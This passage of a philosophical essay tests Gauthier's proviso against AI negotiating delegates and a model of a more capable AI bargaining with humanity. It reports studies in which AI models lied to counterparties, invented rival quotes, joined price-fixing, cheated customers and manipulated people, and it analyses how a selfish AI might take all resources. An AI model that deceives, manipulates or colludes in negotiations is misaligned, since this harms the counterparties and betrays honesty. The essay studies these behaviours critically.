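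But Koons finds another baseline under which nobody would gain by arming. People could estimate how each would fare in a fight using only natural strength and talent, ignoring any acquired weapons or defences. The naturally strong would still start ahead, and Koons concludes that Gauthier has not ruled this baseline out. It would work strangely for AI delegates. A principal buys or rents a delegate, so if the delegate's usefulness in a fight counts as an acquired weapon, it adds nothing to the principal's baseline.

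The stronger party can also copy the weaker party's strategy. In the honest case, where A and B would each have 30 alone and can produce 100 together, B can commit to refusing anything below 50, but A can commit just as firmly to refusing anything below 60. Both 50–50 and 60–40 leave each of them better off than no deal, and if neither gives way, they both end with 30. Whichever of them commits first does well, provided the other finds out in time. Narrow compliance helps B only if something favours her commitment over his.

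Gauthier relies on equal rationality to break this tie, as he does in defending minimax relative concession. Equal rationality gives two people who regard each other as equals a good reason to split the gains evenly. But a bargainer who wants only the larger share, and can make his refusal more credible, may not care what he would do in the other's place. A principal can easily make such a refusal credible by telling a delegate to reject every offer below 60 and leaving it no discretion.

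### When one side is much stronger

Gauthier restricts the proviso to people who expect to gain from dealing with each other. On page 193 he writes that "without the prospect of agreement and society, there would be no morality". If A expects to gain nothing from B's cooperation, he has no reason to accept the proviso in his dealings with her.

A note in *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* (1992) tests this restriction on two people who could gain from promising not to attack each other but have nothing else to offer. Gauthier counts such a promise as cooperation, so they have a reason to stop fighting. But the ban on attack then comes from their agreement, whereas the proviso was supposed to bind them before any agreement. The same article mentions that Jan Narveson, in *The Libertarian Idea* (1988), starts without the proviso and asks which restrictions people would accept to escape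 a war of all against all. Under that approach, the weak get only what the strong will concede in exchange for peace.

The proviso can also fail when cooperation is profitable. A coercer compares a fair deal with what he can take, and a stronger coercer can take more. In the earlier example, the master and slave can each have 30 alone and 100 together. If the master's technology improves, guards cost him less, while the slave still gets 10 under coercion.

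| Cost of guards | Master's gain by force | Master's share under the proviso | What the master would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 50 | The fair division, 50 each |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | More than 60, leaving her less than 40 |
| 20 | 70 | 50 | More than 70, leaving her less than the 30 she could have alone |

Gauthier deals with the middle row on pages 229 and 230, which Uzan-Milofsky quotes. He keeps both narrow compliance and the proviso, which shapes the baseline, but ranks them below the requirement that everyone gain compared with not cooperating. The slave should therefore take a little under 40, since the master will refuse 50–50. This is still much better for her than the 25 she would get by bargaining from the natural distribution of 60 and 10. In the bottom row, no agreement would last without force, because a free slave would leave. If she stays and accepts poor terms because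 she fears the guards, Gauthier calls this acquiescence, not compliance.

Gauthier admits that much cooperation has rested on terms that breach the proviso, and he attributes this to ideology, entrenched history and differences in technology. People may believe that their rulers deserve what they hold, or may never have known other terms. Better information could weaken an ideology, but a technological advantage remains even when everyone understands it. Gauthier says that superior technology makes its owners, in a sense, more rational, because they are better able to get what they want (p. 231). Lehning quotes him as saying that "Morals arise in and from the rational agreement of equals". His argument for the proviso assumes that the parties are equally rational, so he accepts that it does not hold between parties whose technologies are very unequal.

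Gauthier discusses the European arrival in the Americas as a case of unequal technology. He imagines a self-sufficient Columbus who joins the inhabitants in using common land. The crowding makes them worse off, but he gains nothing from their presence, so he does not breach the proviso. Uzan-Milofsky reports the more contentious claim that newcomers who can make much better use of land may settle on it if they keep the proviso and compensate the people living there. Unless the inhabitants were strong enough to insist, they would depend on the newcomers to decide what counts as better use and to pay the compensation.

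A far more capable delegate gives its principal a technological advantage of this kind. In ordinary commerce the law prevents a principal from seizing goods, so A's alternative to a deal may still be 30 and he still has a reason to deal. His advantage is that his delegate may predict what B will accept while revealing little about what A will accept. If the delegate also hides an intention to cheat, it raises q, the chance that a cheat succeeds, which weakens Gauthier's argument for keeping agreements. A therefore has the least reason to accept the proviso when his advantage is greatest, which is also when B most needs its protection.

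Weaker parties can improve their position by joining together. Koons imagines one strong but unproductive person and two weak but productive people. The weak pair can cooperate without the strong person and refuse to bargain from a baseline that rewards strength. Koons also expects the baseline to matter less in large societies, where each person can claim roughly what their participation adds and competition limits any further demand.

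But the strong can combine too. In another of Koons's examples, the fair division gives three people 2 each if they bargain separately. If two of them first form a permanent bloc, they can cooperate without the third and bargain from a higher baseline. The fair division then gives each member of the bloc 3 and the outsider 1.5. The proviso does not forbid this, because the two have not preyed on anybody.

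*Moral Artifice* (Gauthier 1988), a reply to three reviewers, gives a small example of how an advantage can grow inside a fair arrangement. Mabel and Abel invest together at 10 per cent, starting with about $600 and $400. Once Mabel has $700, she can earn 10 per cent alone, so Abel has to bargain with her to keep the fund going. After seven years of dividing the returns by minimax relative concession, Mabel has about $1,238 and Abel has $710. With equal rates of return, they would have had $1,169 and $779. Mabel does better because she has come to need Abel less than he needs her, and she has done nothing the proviso forbids.

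Gauthier opens that reply with a concession from one of the reviewers, Jean Hampton, that anyone who says human beings have objective value must explain what reason a person would have to respect it. This is a reasonable challenge to critics who want to protect the weak by appealing to their worth. But Gauthier faces a similar one, since his theory doesn't protect the weak from somebody who has nothing to gain from them.

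### A model of people bargaining with a more capable AI

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models how unequal dependence can become before a bargain stops protecting the weaker side. The two parties, humanity and the population of AI systems, divide one unit of resources. People receive a share x and the AI keeps the rest. The AI has its own goals and, in the basic case, does not care about people.

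Two quantities describe how much the AI needs people. The first is x̄, the share people must receive to keep supplying the labour and institutions that make the AI fully productive. The second is θ, the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people.

Mohseni separates what people had before AI from what they would have if bargaining failed. Their payoff from a share x of resources is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productively people use resources. Before AI, people held all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. If bargaining fails, they lose a fraction δ of that payoff, through conflict or because the AI outbids them for land and energy. The AI's payoff after a failure is what it could produce with all the resources and no human help, minus any damage people can do to it.

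If people can do no damage, a selfish AI will give up a share x only when 1 − x is greater than θ, because otherwise it does better alone. How much the AI can produce from each unit of resources cancels out of this comparison, so greater capability changes the limit only if it makes the AI less dependent. An agreement can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

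where x_h is the share that restores people's payoff from before AI.

Suppose AI has made s equal to 4, so that people need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before. Let x̄ be 0.10, and let people lose half their earlier payoff if bargaining fails.

| AI's independence (θ) | Most it would give people | Result for people, who had 0.63 before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | An agreement can give them up to 0.86 |
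| 0.80 | 0.20 | An agreement can give them at most 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | No agreement, and they get 0.32 |

In the middle row, people accept an agreement that leaves them worse off than before AI, because they would be even worse off if they refused. In the bottom row, the two sides reach no agreement, because the AI will not give people even the share that would keep them productive. Agreement fails whenever no division gives both sides more than they would get without an agreement.

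The AI's dependence on people does not guarantee them a good bargain either. Mohseni gives the AI a separate measure of bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. As this power approaches its maximum, people's payoff falls to the higher of what they would get if talks failed and what they need to remain productive. In the example this is 0.33, even if the AI cannot produce anything without them.

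People keep some leverage if they can damage the AI. Once it is fully independent, an agreement can restore their earlier position only if the fraction of its potential output they could destroy exceeds the share they need, which is a quarter in this case. Mohseni assumes that the fraction people could destroy shrinks as AI becomes more productive, and that AI becomes less dependent on people, but neither assumption follows from the model. If an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything people have, δ would be zero and people would keep what they had before, even with no leverage.

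At θ = 1, an AI that took all the resources would have exactly what it would have had if people did not exist. It would be no better off because of them, so it would pass the absence test, even though the proviso would seem to forbid it from using what people stand to lose as leverage. Each side's baseline includes all the resources, just as each of two farmers who can reach only one field would have the whole field if the other were absent. Gauthier's rights to the fruits of one's labour might protect what people have made, but they would not protect unworked land or sunlight.

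Mohseni also finds a reason to settle terms early. If people expect the AI to offer worse terms once it is stronger, they may halt its development while they still can, even when both sides could have gained from continuing. A binding promise about later terms could prevent this, so the AI has a selfish reason to promise, before it becomes strong, that it will respect the proviso, provided that something will hold it to the promise afterwards.

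Unlike the AI in the model, AI delegates bargain for principals. Mohseni says that if AI remains a tool, the people who control it become the second party, and their care for everyone else replaces the AI's care for people. A principal who doesn't care about sellers still has to pay for what he needs, but he may need a keyboard without needing any particular seller. In the model, when several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, competition drives each of them down to what it would get without an agreement. A delegate that can approach every seller at once could put ordinary sellers in much the same position, without leaving any of them worse off than if its principal did not exist.

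## Advantages gained by manipulation

A delegate that approaches every seller at once can get a low price honestly, but it can also get one by lying to the sellers, wearing them down or changing what they want. The proviso rules out such tactics only when they leave the other side worse off than if the principal did not exist, and many of these tactics work without doing that.

### What manipulation is

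Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people, by pressuring them until they stop thinking the matter through, or by shaping their desires to suit the manipulator. It differs from rational persuasion, which offers honest reasons and leaves people to judge them, and from coercion, which takes options away. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) draws both distinctions and treats deception as a special case of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a looser definition that covers influencing someone "without their full awareness or understanding".

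Philosophers have not agreed on a sharper definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons and is unwilling to coerce her. He might nag her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty or lead her to doubt her own judgment. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, but the usual definitions miss some of them. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging does not qualify, because Tonya would almost certainly notice it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that charm and peer pressure may not qualify if manipulation has to bypass reason. That definition also covers too much, since people often take another person's word without consciously reasoning about it, even when nobody has manipulated them.

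According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account is Robert Noggle's, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that he thinks she should not. A delegate could do this by deceiving the counterparty with false statements. It could use pressure that bypasses her judgment, such as guilt or exhaustion, so that she agrees before she has thought. Or it could change what she wants, so that she gladly accepts terms she would once have refused.

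Gauthier's test does not require a settled definition, because it compares how people end up and takes no account of the method.

### Two lies about a car

Suppose A's delegate is selling A's car to B. The car is worth 60 to A and 100 to B, so a sale produces a surplus of 40. Minimax relative concession sets the price at 80, so A and B each gain 20.

Now suppose the gearbox is failing, so the car is worth only 70 to B. It is still worth 60 to A, whose valuation already allows for the fault. A's delegate tells B that the gearbox is sound, and she pays 80. This leaves her 10 worse off than if A had never existed, and A 20 better off than he would have been without her. The lie breaches the proviso because part of A's gain comes from B's loss.

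Even here the proviso leaves B worse off than if the delegate had been honest. If the delegate had disclosed the fault, the surplus would have been 10, the fair price 65, and each side's gain 5. Full compensation in Gauthier's sense would be a refund of 10, but B would then have paid 70 for a car she could have had for 65. If the delegate had told the same lie but charged 69, B would have gained 1, and A would have owed her nothing under the proviso.

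In the other version the gearbox is sound, and the delegate invents a rival bid of 94. B pays 95. She is 15 worse off than in an honest sale but still 5 better off than with no deal, so there is no breach under the absence test. Gauthier can still call the price unfair, because B has conceded seven-eighths of what she had at stake and A only an eighth. But that verdict comes from his rule for dividing the surplus, not from the proviso, which was supposed to stop people from taking advantage of each other.

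The proviso protects B better if she could buy elsewhere. Suppose that, without A, she would have bought an equally good car from C for 85 and gained 15. Paying A 95 leaves her 10 worse off than that, so A's lie about another bidder now breaches the proviso. But if C's delegate would have told her the same lie and also charged 95, the proviso again permits A's lie. The absence test compares A's conduct with what B would otherwise have encountered, which may be no better if every seller's delegate lies.

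The two lies also differ in how easily B can detect them. She will discover the lie about the gearbox when the gearbox fails, but she may never learn that the rival bidder did not exist. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a classification of the ways AI agents influence one another, lists identifying what the target cannot check as a skill of deception. A delegate that learned from experience which lies go undetected would tend to lie about rival offers and its principal's limits. With those lies, it can take most of the surplus and still leave B no worse off than she would be without a deal, so the absence test often allows them.

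### Pressure

The delegate can get 95 without saying anything false. It might message B late into the evening, tell her how disappointed A's children will be if the sale falls through, and set a ten-minute deadline that it means to keep. If she gives in at 95, there is no breach under the absence test, just as there was none when the delegate invented a bidder. But A has breached the proviso if she gives in at 105, because she has then paid more than the car is worth to her.

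| What the delegate does | Car's worth to B | Price | B's gain | B's gain from an honest sale | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargains honestly | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | No |
| Hides the failing gearbox | 70 | 80 | −10 | 5 | Yes |
| Invents a rival bidder | 100 | 95 | 5 | 20 | No |
| Wears B down | 100 | 95 | 5 | 20 | No |
| Wears B down further | 100 | 105 | −5 | 20 | Yes |

The table leaves out how unpleasant B found the evening's messages. Her utility includes everything she cares about, so if she would have paid 8 to avoid those messages, buying at 95 leaves her 3 worse off than if A had never existed. The absence test can therefore detect pressure that is unpleasant enough. It is less likely to detect flattery, because B may enjoy it. If a delegate charmed her into paying 95, she would gain 5, even before counting her enjoyment of the evening.

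If B puts up with the messages and then walks away, she has lost 8 but A has gained nothing, so A has not breached the proviso. Gauthier's test counts only outcomes and does not cover attempts. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome. In their view, an attempt always causes process harm, because the manipulator tries to subvert a person's ability to decide for herself. It causes outcome harm only if it changes what she believes or does and leaves her worse off as a result.

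Any way of presenting an offer will influence B, but this does not excuse a delegate that manipulates B deliberately. Defenders of "nudges", which steer people's choices without restricting them, also appeal to unavoidable influence. A surgeon, for example, must describe an operation either by its survival rate or by its death rate, and patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a job applicant on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this does not excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door.

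### The same 15 in a second bargain

The money B lost to the invented bidder also affects her later dealings with A. Suppose each had 30 before the car sale. An honest sale would have raised both to 50, counting the car at its worth to B. After the lie, A has 65 and B has 35. They then find a joint project that would turn their combined 100 into 140. After an honest sale, splitting the gain of 40 equally would have given each of them 70. Starting from 65 and 35, the same split gives A 85 and B 55. Although nobody lies in the second bargain, A still ends with 15 more than he would have had after an honest sale, and B with 15 less.

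Gauthier's theory treats the 15 as an ordinary holding and does not bar it. Lehning quotes his requirement on page 201 that each person must have acquired what he starts with "without taking advantage of any other persons". Gauthier explains taking advantage in terms of the proviso, which the sale satisfied. On page 227 he also includes goods acquired "through exchange", which is how A got the money.

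Gauthier's treatment of the upstream polluter does not help B either. The pollution left the woman downstream with less than she would have had without the polluter, whereas the car sale left B with more than she would have had without A.

We could instead start the second bargain from 30 each, what A and B would have had if they had never met. That would give them 70 each whatever happened in the car sale. But it would also cancel the unequal results of honest trades. If A had been truthful and B had paid 95 because she haggled poorly, A would have to give up that gain too, along with every other profit he had made from her.

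If a delegate sells a hundred cars through the same manipulation, its principal has 1,500 more than honest sales would have brought, and each buyer is 5 better off than if the principal did not exist. The principal can take the whole 1,500 into his next bargain.

### Changing what people want

The absence test measures gains and losses by people's preferences, so a delegate that changes B's preferences also changes the measure. Suppose B wants a car only to get to work, and A's car is worth 100 to her. A's delegate spends several weeks sending her messages that link the car with being admired. She comes to value it at 130 and pays 120. She has gained 10 by her new preferences but lost 20 by her old ones. The test compares her outcome with how she would have fared without A, but it does not specify which preferences to use.

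Hubin and Lambeth illustrate this difficulty with a father called Manny, who would never better himself by leaving his children's preferences less satisfied. While they are young, he stunts their intellectual and social development and uses psychological and neurological techniques to make them want only to serve him. They serve him willingly until he dies, and then, with nothing left to live for, they soon die too. Manny is better off than he would have been without them. Judged by their own preferences, they are no worse off for having had him, because he lets them do the one thing they want. He has not breached the proviso, although Hubin and Lambeth think he is a parasite on his children and violates their rights.

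The obvious repair, which is to consider how an act affects people's lives and ignore whether it satisfies their desires, fails to condemn Hubin and Lambeth's other villain, Dr Demento. He gives people a drug that puts them in a trance for eight hours and refreshes their bodies so well that they need no sleep. During the trance he makes them work in his laboratory and sexually abuses them, and he sells recordings of the abuse abroad. They suffer no ill effects, never find out and never meet anyone who has seen the recordings, so by this test he has not made them worse off. To condemn him, Gauthier has to say that people can be made worse off by something they strongly object to, even if they never learn of it.

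Gauthier therefore faces a dilemma. If he measures harm by its effects on people's lives, his proviso permits what Demento does. If he measures it by preferences, the proviso rules that out but permits what Manny does.

Measuring by preferences also makes the proviso restrict people who do nothing wrong. In another of Hubin and Lambeth's examples, Ellen takes up bodybuilding partly to spite Todd, a former partner who hates the idea and has left on a spacecraft that will never return. She gains by frustrating his wish, so her exercise breaches the proviso. Gauthier can answer that he assumes the parties take no interest in how others fare, whereas Ellen's extra pleasure depends on Todd's objection. That answer does not work for Manny, who profits from his children's labour and would profit just as much if he did not care how they fared.

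Gauthier has another way to resist the verdict on Manny. Hubin and Lambeth say the children's preferences are at least as well satisfied with Manny as without him. That compares servile people who get all they want with the independent people they might have become, who would have wanted many things and got some of them. Gauthier's utilities rank outcomes for one person with one set of preferences. Comparing satisfaction across two sets is much like comparing it between two people, which he designed his theory to avoid. So he could say the comparison has no answer. But then the test cannot show that Manny harmed his children, so it protects them no better than before.

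Gauthier could condemn both men if he had a list of things that are good for people whatever they want, such as health and independence. He cannot easily adopt such a list, because he wants to give reasons to sceptics who deny that anything has value apart from what people prefer.

### Can Gauthier answer Manny?

Gauthier's best reply is that utility, in *Morals by Agreement*, measures only considered preferences. A person expresses a considered preference in both her attitudes and her choices, and it must rest on adequate experience and reflection. The children's wish to serve does not meet this standard, because Manny kept them from developing the ability to reflect on it. Gauthier then needs another measure of how they fare. The natural one is what they would have wanted after a normal upbringing, and by that measure Manny has harmed them badly.

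This answers the case as Hubin and Lambeth tell it, but it would not work against a more patient Manny. He could educate his children well, let them meet people who live differently, and shape their desires so thoroughly that they still choose to serve him. Gauthier could not reject that choice on the basis of its content. The blog Crawl Across the Ocean (2009) quotes him as saying that prudence is rational for those with "a considered preference for being prudent" but not for those who, on full reflection, have no such preference. By the same reasoning, someone who reflects fully and still prefers servitude has made no mistake.

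A skilful delegate resembles the patient Manny more than the crude one. B may test-drive the car, read the reviews, sleep on it and still want it at 120, because the delegate has given her a desire that holds up when she examines it. The better the delegate is at this, the less Gauthier's requirement protects her. He could exclude preferences that someone else planted for their own profit, but parents, teachers and advertisers shape everyone's desires, often with some benefit to themselves. To explain which influences disqualify a preference, he would need a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have failed to agree on one.

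Requiring preferences to be considered doesn't rule out the invented bidder. The delegate changed B's beliefs but not how much she wants the car, and on reflection she would still rather pay 95 than go without it. Gauthier defines a rational choice as one that best satisfies a person's preferences given what she believes, so B chooses rationally when she pays 95.

When A's delegate gets B to pay 95 by inventing a rival, Gauthier has to rely on equal rationality to object. His ideal bargainers are equally rational and know one another's preferences, so none of them would fall for a made-up rival, and B would pay 80. This explains why 95 is the wrong price. But equal rationality is an assumption about an imagined bargain. It doesn't require A's delegate to behave as if B were equally well informed, or A to give back the 15 afterwards. A principal with a very persuasive delegate could even cite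 Gauthier's remark that superior technology makes its owners more rational.

Equal rationality protects Manny's children even less. Gauthier says that morality arises from the agreement of equals, and Manny has made sure his children are not his equals. If the theory protects only people who can reason as well as those they deal with, the most damaging manipulation, which weakens a person's ability to reason, also removes her protection. Gauthier would presumably reply that the children should count as the equals they would have been. That is sensible, but it bases their moral standing on what they could have become, which a selfish Manny has no reason to care about.

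Gauthier cannot appeal to the right to one's own powers to object to what Manny did without first settling how to measure harm, because he derives that right from the proviso. He says that each person identifies with her physical and mental capacities, and Lehning quotes him as saying that this gives her a "normative sense of self". Stunting a child's mind looks like a plain violation of the right to those capacities. But if harm is measured by preferences, Manny has not worsened his children's situation and so has not violated the proviso.

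### How AI bargainers behave

The gap in the proviso would matter less if manipulation seldom worked. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested this with five language models, each of which bargained against a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a private maximum price, which was always higher than the seller's private minimum. In each round, both sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price met or exceeded the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Without a deal after six rounds, both got nothing. The researchers varied which side knew the other's limit and ran 80 bargains per model under each arrangement.

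Another language model, GPT-5.2, scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against one's own interest), with 1 meaning misleading but technically true. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. One Claude Opus 4.7 seller misrepresented its costs twice in a single bargain and claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. The uninformed side was mildly trusting, averaging from 2.25 to 2.69 on a similar scale. A second judge model recorded outright lies more often but ranked the experiments in nearly the same order.

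The dishonest side still did worse, taking 28 to 42 per cent of the surplus on average. In the car sale, that would be 11 to 17 of the 40, compared with 20 from an even split. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this mainly to the offers. The uninformed agents didn't know the other side's limit, and in about two-thirds of bargains they opened with a price beyond it. The informed agents made less demanding opening offers and conceded more. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's bargains, an uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, so the informed seller's misleading messages had not been helping the seller.

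Training for profit changed this. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its share of the surplus. Trained buyers and trained sellers both got better prices from an untrained opponent, and both became less honest. The sellers' honesty scores fell by up to 0.72. Under one of the two training methods, trained sellers obtained an average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to refuse. This breaches the proviso, as it does when the buyer in the car sale pays 105.

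The trained buyers seem to have gained their price advantage through what they wrote, since it almost disappeared when the researchers removed the messages. The trained sellers still got high prices without messages, because they relied on aggressive offers. But in one arrangement the share of bargains they closed fell from 63 per cent to 2.5 per cent, so they seem to have needed the messages to get those offers accepted. These results come from one small model and may not hold for larger ones.

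Newer and much stronger models have invented rival offers without any such training by the people testing them. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. All three models lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a discount. Claude then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false quote. If the supplier still made a profit at that price, this case is like that of the invented bidder, except that the buyer tells the lie, and there is no breach under the absence test.

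Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, never lied by that standard, and it made more money than any of the three, averaging $15,515 a year against $9,235 for Opus 5.5. A principal can therefore have a delegate that is both honest and profitable. Stopping one kind of misconduct does not stop the rest, however. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how the previous version, Opus 5, invented competitors' quotes and took part in price-fixing schemes. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times but still lied to suppliers.

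Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one answer. The model had this goal in both conditions, but the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in one and not to deceive in the other. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, the participants reported their views and chose whether to commit money in line with them.

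The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it changed people's minds. Counting a delegate's tactics would therefore be a poor way to estimate how much the other person lost. The model was not bargaining with the participants, so the study does not show what they would have lost in a negotiation over price. Measuring that would require knowing what each person would have paid an honest delegate and how she would have fared with no deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues could calculate both because they set their agents' limits themselves, but a real buyer's limit is much harder to discover.

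## Advantages from better information and a better negotiator

A delegate that discovers a buyer's limit doesn't need to lie to her. In the car sale, A's car is worth 60 to him and 100 to B, and the fair price is 80. A's delegate got 95 by inventing a rival bidder. It could also have got 95 by keeping quiet about something B had misjudged, working out from her behaviour how much she would pay, reading that figure in her private messages, or bargaining better than she does.

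### Keeping quiet

Suppose B believes that the car is worth 90 to A. She thinks they have only 10 to share, so she offers 95 to split it equally. A's delegate knows that A would take anything above 60, and it accepts without comment. B thinks she has conceded half of what she had at stake, but she has actually conceded seven-eighths.

A has not breached the proviso, because B is 5 better off than she would be if A did not exist. A's delegate failed to correct B's mistake but did not cause it, and the proviso lets people pass up a chance to make others better off.

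That defence fails when the sale itself leaves the buyer worse off. Suppose the gearbox is failing, the delegate says nothing about it, and B pays 80 for a car that is worth only 70 to her. Silence alone would have left her where she was, but A also sold her the car, and the sale leaves her 10 worse off than she would have been without him. The absence test applies to the whole dealing, so it does not distinguish silence from a lie with the same result. Any reason for thinking it worse to lie about the gearbox than to keep quiet about it must come from outside the proviso.

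When A is the buyer, whether A breaches the proviso can depend on what would have happened without A. Suppose B owns an old violin that she believes is worth 50. A's delegate recognises that it would fetch 1,000, offers 60, and B accepts. If she would otherwise have sold it to a neighbour for 50, she is 10 better off because of A. If she would otherwise have kept it and learned its value from a valuer a week later, she is 940 worse off and A has breached the proviso. The delegate behaved the same way in both cases and probably did not know which one it was in.

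Some sellers also know more than their customers about what the customers need. A driver who pays a garage for a new gearbox often cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the old one had failed. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated credence goods markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing four experts and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and cured only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and cured both. A cure was worth 10 to the customer, who could instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

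Erlei and Meub calculate that if experts may do as they like, selfish ones will always give the cheap treatment, and competition will bring their price down to 3. If experts can charge only for the treatment they give, competition will lead them to treat customers honestly and charge 3 or 7.

| What happens to the customer | Small problem | Big problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays away | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
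| The expert always gives the cheap treatment, for 3 | 7 | −3 | 2 |
| The expert treats her honestly, for 3 or 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

A customer with a big problem who is cheated ends up 4.6 worse off than if she had stayed away. But customers do not know in advance which problem they have, and on average they gain 0.4 by going. Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, measures what an agreement is worth to someone by its expected utility, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. An expert who would cheat every customer passes the absence test if we apply it to expected utility, but if we apply it to what actually happens, he breaches the proviso whenever the problem is big.

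In the simulations, GPT-5.1 experts with no special instructions tried to cheat when they could. When each market lasted one round, most customers stayed away unless experts had to cure every problem or were instructed to put overall welfare first. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers came, but the experts kept cheating. The customers' agents looked for low prices and did not consider which treatment an expert would profit from giving. Letting the agents recognise experts who had treated their customers before had small and inconsistent effects. Only experts instructed to care about other people's incomes largely stopped cheating.

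OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 with stronger models, which may be harder to cheat. But the customers' agents had answered every question about the rules correctly before the simulations started, so B cannot count on her own delegate to make up for what she doesn't know.

### Working out the other side's limit

Now suppose B makes no mistake about the car. She asks how soon she can collect it, mentions that her old one has broken down, and raises her offer quickly. A's delegate concludes that she would pay about 100, so it asks for 95 and refuses to go lower, and she pays that price.

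A gains 35 and B gains 5, the same as when the delegate invented a rival bidder. The absence test depends only on these results, so it cannot distinguish a delegate that listens carefully from one that lies. Gauthier's rule for dividing the surplus cannot distinguish them either, because 95 is equally far from the fair price in both cases. Neither part of his theory explains why most people would condemn the lie but allow the inference.

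AI delegates can reveal a buyer's budget without being asked. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain with one another over real cars, electronic devices and houses. The seller's delegate knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's delegate had a budget that ranged from 80 per cent of that cost to 120 per cent of the retail price. Although every buyer's delegate had instructions to get the lowest price it could, those with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and the average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels. A seller who saw a delegate settle quickly could reasonably guess that its budget was large.

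Knowing the other side's limit can be worth a lot. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a supplier and a purchaser who had up to ten rounds to agree on a price. The supplier's cost and the purchaser's limit were 40 and 120 in one set of bargains and 70 and 150 in the other, so the surplus was 80 in both. The researchers gave the supplier one of four levels of information: only its own cost, a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other suppliers, or that confirmation plus the purchaser's limit.

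Suppliers who knew the limit took up to 56 per cent of the surplus in the first set and 68 per cent in the second. Those shares correspond to prices of about 85 and 124, compared with 80 and 110 for an even split. The purchaser still gained about 35 and 26, so neither price breaches the proviso.

The effect was uneven, however, and Huang and colleagues ran each condition only three times. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first set and raised it in the second. In the second set, suppliers who knew that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative closed almost no deals. When no deal closed, both sides lost everything they could have gained from trading. The proviso does not apply to that loss, because nobody profited from it.

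Knowing a counterparty's limit does not guarantee a good price. The informed models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested took less than half of the surplus on average, so a principal who wants to benefit from a counterparty's secrets may need a delegate trained to seek profit.

Huang and colleagues speak of exploitation when an informed party does better, and the group does worse, than if that party had lacked the extra information. Gauthier instead compares the outcome with what would have happened if that party had been absent. In the car sale, B is 15 worse off than if A had lacked the extra information, but 5 better off than if A had been absent. A higher price moves money from B to A without reducing the total, so Huang and colleagues' formal definition covers the sale at 95 only if the group's welfare depends on how evenly people share the gains.

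### Taking private information

A's delegate might instead learn B's limit by reading messages not meant for it. If it then charges her 95, the results are the same again. Under Gauthier's two-part test for rights, B has a right to keep the figure secret only if A would breach the proviso by taking it. A would not breach it, because B still gains 5, so she has no such right under this test.

Gauthier's argument for a right to one's own powers does not protect B's knowledge of what she would pay, even though that knowledge belongs to her mind and A could not have drawn on it if she did not exist. The argument assumes that using a person's powers interferes with her own use of them, but B knows as much after the delegate has copied the figure as she did before. She can no longer keep the figure secret from A, but secrecy was useful to her only because A was there to bargain with, so by the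 absence test she has lost nothing.

B has a better case if A's delegate passes the information on to another seller. Suppose C would have sold her a similar car for 85, but A's delegate sells C information about her limit, and C now asks for 95. B has lost 10 in a bargain she would have had without A, and A has profited from it.

The proviso also gives some protection to information that took work to produce. Suppose B spends a week finding a dealer who is selling off cars cheaply, and A's delegate copies her notes and buys the whole stock first. A has deprived her of the benefit of her work and must compensate her in full. But if the dealer has enough cars for both, she loses nothing and A owes her nothing, even if he makes a large profit from her notes.

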